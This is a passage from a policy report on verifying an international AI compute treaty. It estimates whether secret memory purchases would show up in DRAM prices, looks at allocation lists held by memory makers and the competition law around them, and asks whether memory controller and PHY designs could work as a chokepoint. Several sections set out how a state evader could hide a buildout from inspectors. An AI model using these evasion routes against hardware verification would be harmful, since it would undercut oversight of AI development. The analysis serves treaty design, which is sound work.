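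In November, TrendForce found that some cloud companies had begun cutting their demand for server memory, but that others quickly bought what they gave up. If cuts by some of the world's largest buyers can go unnoticed in total demand, a treaty body watching that total could also miss a modest secret purchase.

Analysts did better when they followed individual products. TrendForce reported on August 4 that Nvidia was considering shorter HBM stacks and older HBM4 for its Rubin Ultra GPU, in a review that by its account had begun about a month earlier. It also reported that several cloud companies were considering less HBM for their own chips. Its analysis of Nvidia's halved SOCAMM capacity drew on suppliers' plans for 2027. But such reports are hard to check. When SemiAnalysis reported in July that circuit-board problems had delayed a Rubin Ultra rack to 2028, Nvidia replied only that "Our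 roadmap is intact", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026).

### The missing orders for Rubin CPX

The Korean publication The Elec reported that the industry considered Rubin CPX, Nvidia's GDDR7 accelerator, "effectively cancelled". According to PC Gamer's *It looks like Nvidia's AI inference GPU won't see the light of day*, The Elec based this on the fact that circuit-board and memory suppliers had no orders of the size the product would need. Nvidia had planned to sell CPX at the end of 2026, so suppliers should already have been increasing production.

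The reasoning was sound, but Nvidia had probably already said that CPX was on hold. At Nvidia's March conference, vice president Ian Buck told reporters that "we've pulled CPX. It's still a good idea", according to a transcript in Tom's Hardware (2026). CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* also described the CPX rack as on hold that month. The Elec's report seems to have come later, because DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's Rubin CPX plans clouded as Groq gains bigger inference role* links the doubts about CPX to the larger role for Groq's chips that Nvidia described at the conference. If so, the public learned of the missing orders only after Nvidia had disclosed the change, though suppliers may have noticed them sooner.

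The conclusion that Nvidia canceled Rubin CPX may also have been wrong. *Nvidia Reportedly Restarts and Redesigns Rubin CPX GPU for AI Prefill*, a post on a little-known site, says Nvidia has revived the chip with 168 GB of HBM4 instead of GDDR7 and plans mass production in early 2027. The claim needs better confirmation. If it is true, GDDR7 suppliers were right that nobody was ordering memory for CPX, but they could not tell whether the chip had been canceled or redesigned. The redesigned chip would also be included in a count of HBM.

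The case is a weak precedent for finding secret projects. Nvidia had announced the chip, its memory capacity and its launch date, so suppliers knew what orders to expect and could notice that those orders were missing. To find a secret project, suppliers would have to notice extra orders without knowing what the buyer was building or how much memory it needed.

### How large a hidden order would have to be

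If a government secretly bought the 12.8 PB of memory needed for 100,000 accelerators as ordinary DRAM in one quarter, the order would take about 0.1% of world output, which is about 13,000 PB a quarter.

The effect on prices depends on how readily other buyers give up memory when it gets more expensive. Makers can add little output within a quarter, so other buyers would have to give up as much memory as the government took. If they reduce their purchases by 1% for every 5% that the price rises, then

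price rise (%) ≈ 5 × hidden order as a percentage of quarterly output.

The factor of 5 is an assumption. The true figure could be higher, because demand has been quite insensitive to price during the shortage. A factor of 10 would double every price rise in the table.

| Accelerators equipped | Memory | Share of a quarter's output | Price rise | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.28 PB | 0.01% | 0.05% | Far below any published estimate's precision |
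| 100,000 | 12.8 PB | 0.1% | 0.5% | A tenth of the width of a TrendForce forecast range |
| 1 million | 128 PB | 1% | 5% | The full width of a forecast range |
| 7 million | 900 PB | 7% | 35% | The steepest quarterly rise before this shortage |

In a calm market, a hidden order would begin to stand out at roughly one million accelerators. Early in the shortage, TrendForce's first forecasts were wrong by more than 35 percentage points, so an order for seven million might have passed as forecasting error. The buyer could also spread purchases evenly over a year, which would reduce the effect in each quarter by three-fourths.

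The accelerators would also need server memory. At 2 terabytes for every eight accelerators, as in the H100 server used to test OOM, the total memory per accelerator would nearly triple, and an order for about 350,000 accelerators would have the same effect as an order for one million without server memory. If each drew about a kilowatt, like an H100 in a data center, 350,000 accelerators would use about 350 megawatts, 35 times the power at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find a site. The buyer would need to spread them over many sites to avoid detection, but monitoring power use would still be more sensitive than monitoring memory prices.

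Prices would respond more strongly in smaller markets. If GDDR made up 3% of all DRAM, a quarter's output would be about 400 PB and the order for 100,000 accelerators would take 3% of it, which by the same formula would raise GDDR prices by about 16%. But makers could shift wafers from DDR5 to GDDR7 over a few months, spreading the increase across both. The spot market is also small, so a buyer who wanted to stay hidden would avoid it and place several ordinary-looking contracts.

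Price estimates would also arrive too late. TrendForce published its third-quarter results on December 1, five months after the quarter began. A cluster of 100,000 H100-class accelerators could do enough computation to reach the draft agreement's ban within hours.

### Stockpiles, phones and new factories

Ordinary events often change memory demand far more than a hidden order would. The largest effect probably comes from buyers who fear a shortage and order early. If server buyers kept one more week of stock, they would order over 200 PB extra even at 2024 volumes, about 16 times the memory for 100,000 accelerators. *Memory prices rebound as supply tightens, with global buyers facing higher costs* (Han, 2026) reports that early buying of this kind helped push prices up again in mid-June 2026. A rumor that a treaty would soon restrict memory could also trigger early buying, which could hide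 a real stockpile.

Phones cause smaller but still confusing swings. A phone launch that sold a million units more than planned, at 12 GB each, would need nearly as much memory as the hidden order. Changes across the whole phone market are much larger. Makers shipped 289.7 million phones in the first quarter of 2026, 4.1% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC. At TrendForce's average of 8.5 GB per phone, that drop of about 12 million phones would have freed about 105 PB. A treaty body could correct for phone sales, which several firms track, but the uncertainty in the correction would be larger than the order it was looking for.

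New factories would also mask a buildout by adding supply. World DRAM shipments grew by only about 4% in the third quarter of 2026, but that growth was about 500 PB, or 40 times the hidden order. When more fabs open in 2028, prices may fall, and a secret buyer would only make them fall slightly less. Nobody could measure the difference without knowing how far prices would otherwise have fallen. A government planning a buildout would also save money by waiting for a glut.

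### Allocation lists

Memory makers have much better information than the public. When they cannot fill every order, they decide how much each customer gets. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) describes makers judging customers' real needs and balancing the claims of their most important customers. The resulting records would normally list each customer's name, the product, and the quantities requested and allocated.

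With these lists, a treaty body could compare each customer's memory orders with its known business instead of with world output. A phone brand that sells 10 million phones a quarter needs about 85 PB at the average capacity. If it also placed the hidden order of 12.8 PB that moves the world price by half a percent, its total would be 15% too large, and inspectors could ask why. The same 12.8 PB would add only 2.5% to the order of a brand that sells 60 million phones, and inspectors could miss it.

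Lists would also give earlier warning, because makers allocate memory before they ship it and long-term agreements extend for years. Comparing requests with allocations would help too, because a new company that asked for a large quantity and received little would never appear in shipping data. Inspectors might be most interested in customers with no visible product, such as a recently founded trading firm that wanted thousands of server modules.

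A capable evader would place its orders through a cloud company. Outsiders can't count installed servers the way they can count phones sold, so a cloud company's request for another 12.8 PB would look like normal growth. Inspectors would need access to its data centers to compare the memory it received with the servers it had. Sales through distributors would be another gap. The lists would also be worthless if the memory maker were helping the evader, which is a particular concern when the government backing the project also controls the factory.

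### What competition law would require

Allocation lists are among a memory company's most sensitive documents, and sharing them with competitors could be illegal. Competition law in the United States, the European Union and South Korea forbids rivals to fix prices or divide up customers, and exchanging confidential plans can itself break the law. Authorities have particular reason to watch this industry because its companies have fixed prices before. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and agreed to pay fines of $300 million and $185 million respectively. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine DRAM makers a total of €331 million for a cartel, but did not fine Micron because it had reported the cartel.

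Each maker would therefore have to send its list directly to the treaty body, which could not share the information with the other makers. Inspectors need quantities and names but not prices, so the companies could leave prices out. Staff who saw the lists should also have to wait before taking a job with a memory maker or a large buyer.

Published totals could also reveal companies' sales to their rivals. Only three established companies make GDDR7, so if the body published their combined sales to phone, server and graphics customers, each company could subtract its own sales and learn the total for the other two. If only two companies made a product, each would learn the other's exact figure. The body could publish yearly figures after a delay, or publish no figures for individual products.

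Governments would probably have to make reporting compulsory by national law, because a voluntary scheme designed by the companies could look like an agreement among competitors. EU courts treat conduct differently when the law leaves companies no choice, and the other countries with memory factories could write explicit antitrust protection into the laws that carry out the treaty.

The greatest legal risk would come after the body found a suspicious customer. If it told all the makers and they each stopped selling to that customer, the customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. A government order suspending the sales would protect the makers better, and the customer could challenge it in court. This would be slower, but an evader would learn less about how inspectors had found it, as long as the court kept the lists secret.

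## Controlling memory controller and PHY designs

A treaty could try to control the designs of the circuits in a processor that run its memory chips, instead of relying on the chips' prices and customer lists. Far fewer companies design these circuits than buy memory, and a processor cannot use GDDR7 or LPDDR5X without them.

### What the circuits do

The memory controller is digital logic that sets the order of reads and writes, and it refreshes the memory cells before they lose their data. The PHY (physical layer) turns the controller's commands into electrical signals on the processor's pins and interprets the signals that come back.

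A GDDR7 PHY is hard to design because its signals are very fast and their voltages are close together. *Breaking the Memory Bandwidth Boundary* (2025), a paper from Innosilicon, a Chinese company that sells such designs, explains the main problems. GDDR6 uses two voltages, one for 0 and one for 1. GDDR7 at full speed uses three, so two consecutive signals can carry three bits. At 32 Gb/s per pin, each signal lasts about 47 trillionths of a second and travels only about 7 millimeters along a circuit board in that time. Several signals are therefore on the wire at once, and each distorts the ones behind it.

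The three voltages are about 0.3 volts apart, less than half the gap in GDDR6, so the receiver must correct the distortion precisely. It typically uses the last five to seven signals to estimate how much of each remains on the wire, and subtracts that amount before reading the next one. Because temperature and supply voltage drift while the chip runs, the PHY must also recalibrate regularly.

LPDDR5X is about a third as fast per pin, but its signals use only 0.5 volts. Design & Reuse's *Beyond Limits* adds that packages where two sets of dies share the same wires produce reflections that blur the signal.

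### How companies license them

Many chip designers license memory controllers and PHYs instead of developing them. The licensor usually delivers the controller as source code, which the customer can turn into circuits on any manufacturing process. The PHY usually comes as a finished layout for one process at one foundry. Synopsys supplies its DDR5 PHY this way, and Design & Reuse's *GDDR7 Memory PHY for TSMC N5P* lists a Cadence design for a single TSMC process. Both companies are American.

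A customer can buy the controller and PHY from different companies because the industry has a standard connection between them. A presentation at Future of Memory and Storage (2025), an industry conference, describes a GDDR7 product that combines a Cadence PHY with a controller from Rambus, another American company. Chip designers want GDDR7 because it is cheaper for the bandwidth it supplies. According to the presentation, one HBM3 stack has 1.6 times the bandwidth of four GDDR7 chips, but the HBM3 system costs four times as much.

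Licensors charge a fee, a royalty on each chip sold, or both. Zhongyin Microelectronics, a Chinese chip-design company, sets its royalties as a share of the chip's price or a fixed amount per chip, according to its draft listing document on HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange. Royalty records would give inspectors a count of chips, but the main sellers of memory interfaces earn most of their design revenue from fees. A draft listing document from another Chinese company, VeriSilicon, also on HKEX, gives 2025 figures for the largest licensors without naming them. Synopsys and Rambus can be identified from their founding years and home countries. Synopsys earned 91% of its design revenue from fees, and Rambus earned nearly all of its design revenue from them. These figures cover every type of design the companies license, not only memory interfaces.

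### The suppliers

| Supplier | Country | GDDR7 | LPDDR5X or newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | United States | PHY, 36 Gb/s | LPDDR6/5X PHY and controller, 14.4 Gb/s |
| Synopsys | United States | None listed | LPDDR6/5X PHY, 14.4 Gb/s |
| Rambus | United States | Controller only, 40 Gb/s | LPDDR5X controller |
| OPENEDGES | South Korea | None listed | LPDDR6/5X PHY and controller |
| InPsytech | Taiwan | None listed | LPDDR5X PHY, 8.5 Gb/s |
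| Innosilicon | China | PHY and controller, 32 Gb/s; 40 Gb/s demonstrated | LPDDR6/5X PHY and controller, 14.4 Gb/s |
| Zhongyin | China | None listed | LPDDR5X PHY |
| Niuxin | China | None listed | LPDDR5 only, 6.4 Gb/s on a Chinese process |

The speeds come from the companies' own announcements and product pages, including those of Cadence, Synopsys and Rambus (*GDDR Memory Controller IP*). For InPsytech, the source is Design & Reuse's *LPDDR5X 7nm/6nm PHY*. OPENEDGES (2026) announced its first LPDDR6/5X license in April 2026. Innosilicon (2026) had delivered its LPDDR6 design to a customer by January, and says it is the only licensor to have put GDDR7 designs into mass production.

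Only three companies in the table license GDDR7 designs, and the only one that sells both the controller and the PHY under its own name is Chinese. The United States therefore could not deny China GDDR7 interfaces by restricting US companies, though a treaty that included China could cover all three. Companies other than the eight in the table may also supply LPDDR5X designs. Design & Reuse's online catalog lists 374 PHYs for the DDR family, which includes LPDDR and GDDR, but that total includes old generations and counts many designs once per manufacturing process.

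Chinese suppliers' designs perform worse when they have to be made in Chinese factories. Niuxin reached 8.4 Gb/s with DDR5 on a more advanced process but 6.4 Gb/s on a domestic one, according to Design & Reuse's *Niuxin's domestic advanced process DDR5/LPDDR5 IPs have both achieved a breakthrough* (2026). At 6.4 Gb/s, a chip with Crescent Island's bandwidth would need about 1,900 data pins instead of 1,280. Intel's interface already seems to occupy three sides of its chip, so a Chinese equivalent would need a larger chip or several chips joined together.

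### The software restriction of 2025

The United States briefly stopped the largest licensors from selling another product, chip-design software, to China. In late May 2025, BIS sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the three main sellers, which together had more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). *US lifts chip design export curbs on China* (Ma and Zhong, 2025) reports that the letter to Siemens, dated May 23, restricted design software and related technology for customers in China.

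Synopsys received its letter on May 29 and suspended its financial guidance the same day (Synopsys, 2025). Its shares fell more than 10% over two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025). Tech Monitor reports that Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services and take no new orders. The company acted before the scope of the restriction was clear. In early June, Trivium China's *Synopsys halts China sales amid uncertainty over EDA export controls* (2025) described the exact coverage as uncertain, and Synopsys's public statements did not specify whether the restriction covered licensed designs such as PHYs.

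According to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025), Washington imposed the restriction because Beijing was slow to approve rare-earth exports, a delay that Washington thought violated the spirit of a trade agreement reached in Geneva. BIS withdrew the restriction on July 2, less than six weeks after imposing it, as the two governments carried out a new trade deal.

The episode is good evidence that a government can, within days, stop a few licensors from selling. It is weak evidence of the effect on chip design, because an advanced processor usually takes more than a year to develop and the reported harm fell on the sellers. A ban on PHY licenses might also work more slowly than a software ban, because chip designers need regular software updates and renewals but can keep using a PHY layout they already have for as long as the foundry runs that process.

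The way the restriction ended is also a warning for a treaty, because other governments have little reason to rely on a control that one government can impose and then trade away in an unrelated dispute. Treaty rules on designs would have to bind all parties and be difficult for any one of them to suspend.

### Designs as a chokepoint

Of the four tests of a chokepoint, GDDR7 designs do fairly well on the number of suppliers. They are also recognizable, because a wide memory interface consists of many identical blocks, usually along the edges of the chip, that anyone with the layout can count. The other two tests, legitimate buyers and substitution, are harder to pass.

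Phones and game consoles need the same memory controller and PHY blocks as accelerators. Synopsys markets its LPDDR6/5X PHY for mobile and consumer products among other uses, and Innosilicon reports that its designs have gone into more than 10 billion chips. A treaty body that licensed every sale would spend most of its time on ordinary products.

Buyers could also copy designs instead of buying new licenses. A controller's source code is as easy to copy as any other file. A copied PHY is less useful because its layout is specific to one manufacturing process. An evader with a stolen layout for TSMC's N5P process would have to get the chip made at TSMC, where inspectors might find it, or redraw the layout for another foundry.

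A capable evader could design its own PHY instead of licensing one. According to VeriSilicon's listing document, leading chip companies once built most such blocks themselves and now find it increasingly impractical to do so for every function. Even Nvidia's networking unit licensed a DDR5 PHY from Synopsys (2020). But Nvidia presumably designs the GDDR7 interfaces for its own graphics processors, and a government project could concentrate on the one block it lacked. Zhongyin has 317 research and technical staff, and its development projects usually take 90 to 540 days. If that is typical, refusing a license would delay a well-funded project by perhaps a year or two.

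### Reporting wide interfaces

A narrower rule would require licensors and foundries to report any processor whose memory interface exceeded a stated width, measured in data pins between the processor and its memory, without restricting licensing. Phones and accelerators use similar interface blocks but in very different numbers. Cadence's *GDDR6 PHY IP for Samsung 7nm/14nm* describes a block that serves 32 data pins. Customers repeat the block to make a wider interface, so a 512-pin interface would need 16 copies.

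| Processor | Memory | Data pins | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone | LPDDR5X | 64 | 68 GB/s |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra, one of its four chips | LPDDR4X | 256 | 137 GB/s |
| PlayStation 5 | GDDR6 | 256 | 448 GB/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | GDDR7 | 512 | 1,792 GB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX, as announced | GDDR7 | about 512 | about 2,000 GB/s |
| Apple M3 Ultra | LPDDR5 | 1,024 | 819 GB/s |
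| Nvidia Vera CPU | LPDDR5X | 1,024 | 1,200 GB/s |
| Intel D270 (Crescent Island) | LPDDR5X | 1,280 | 1,500 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | 6,144 | 4,800 GB/s |

A single pin limit for all kinds of memory would work badly because a GDDR7 pin carries about three times as much data as an LPDDR5X pin. A limit just above 1,024 pins would cover Crescent Island but miss Rubin CPX. A limit of 512 would cover both, but it would also cover many server processors. A processor with 12 channels of DDR5, for example, has 768 data pins. Separate limits would be better, perhaps 512 pins for GDDR and 1,280 for LPDDR and DDR.

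Even then, Rubin CPX and the RTX 5090 would have the same width, so the rule would treat an AI chip and a gaming chip alike. That matters less for a reporting requirement than for a ban. Nvidia's foundry would report the RTX 5090's processor design once, and that report would also cover the RTX PRO 5500, which uses the same die. The world probably produces dozens of such designs a year, whereas requiring card sellers to report would mean millions of sales records.

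Foundries are better placed to report than licensors. A licensor that delivers one 32-pin block may not know how many copies the customer will use, though some licensors see the whole design. Innosilicon, for example, offers to work directly with customers on the chip's layout, according to Design & Reuse's *GDDR7 PHY & Controller*. The foundry always receives the die's complete layout, because it makes the masks from it, so it would also see interfaces that the customer designed in-house. Licensors could give earlier warning, since customers normally choose a PHY before they finish the layout.

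Designers could avoid the limit by splitting the interface. The M3 Ultra consists of two joined dies with 512 pins each, so a per-die limit would count only half of its width. Zhongyin already sells links for joining dies in one package. A designer could also put the whole interface on a separate die made with an older process, as AMD does in its server processors. The foundry that made the computing die would see no memory interface, and the other die might come from an older factory that the treaty did not monitor. Packaging plants would therefore also have to report the combined width.

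The rule would miss Groq's SRAM-based chips. It would cover DRAM stacked on a processor, such as Qualcomm's HBC, if it counted the connections between the dies as data pins.

### Compared with inspecting the processor

Inspectors who have a finished accelerator gain little from a report on its memory interface, because they can count the memory chips on the board, look up the pins and measure the total DRAM bandwidth with a test program. The report would mainly help with processors they have not seen. It would arrive when the foundry received the layout, months before the first chips left the factory.

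It would also help inspectors pick out AI chips among the phone, PC and networking chips that use most of the advanced logic wafers. A processor with 64 memory pins is unlikely to be an accelerator for large models, but inspectors would have reason to examine one with 1,280 that its designer had declared as a networking chip.

A layout report would also record hardware the maker had switched off, such as the 64 data pins that Nvidia leaves unused on the RTX PRO 6000D. Inspectors could check these reports by photographing the dies of finished chips. TechInsights' *SK hynix MDHD5722001 D1a 8 Gb GDDR7 Memory Floorplan Analysis* (2026) identifies the functional blocks of a GDDR7 die from such images.

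But the same layout also shows how many arithmetic units a chip has. If the treaty limited only operations per second, foundries could report estimated computing speed directly, and the width of the memory interface would be a minor cross-check. Width would matter more if the treaty also restricted inference, because a foundry could multiply the width by the speed of each pin to estimate a chip's bandwidth before making it.

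Governments could try the idea without a treaty. BIS gives packages without HBM a higher transistor allowance, and it could limit that allowance to packages that also have no wide GDDR or LPDDR interface. A designer could then no longer qualify by replacing HBM with 16 GDDR7 chips.
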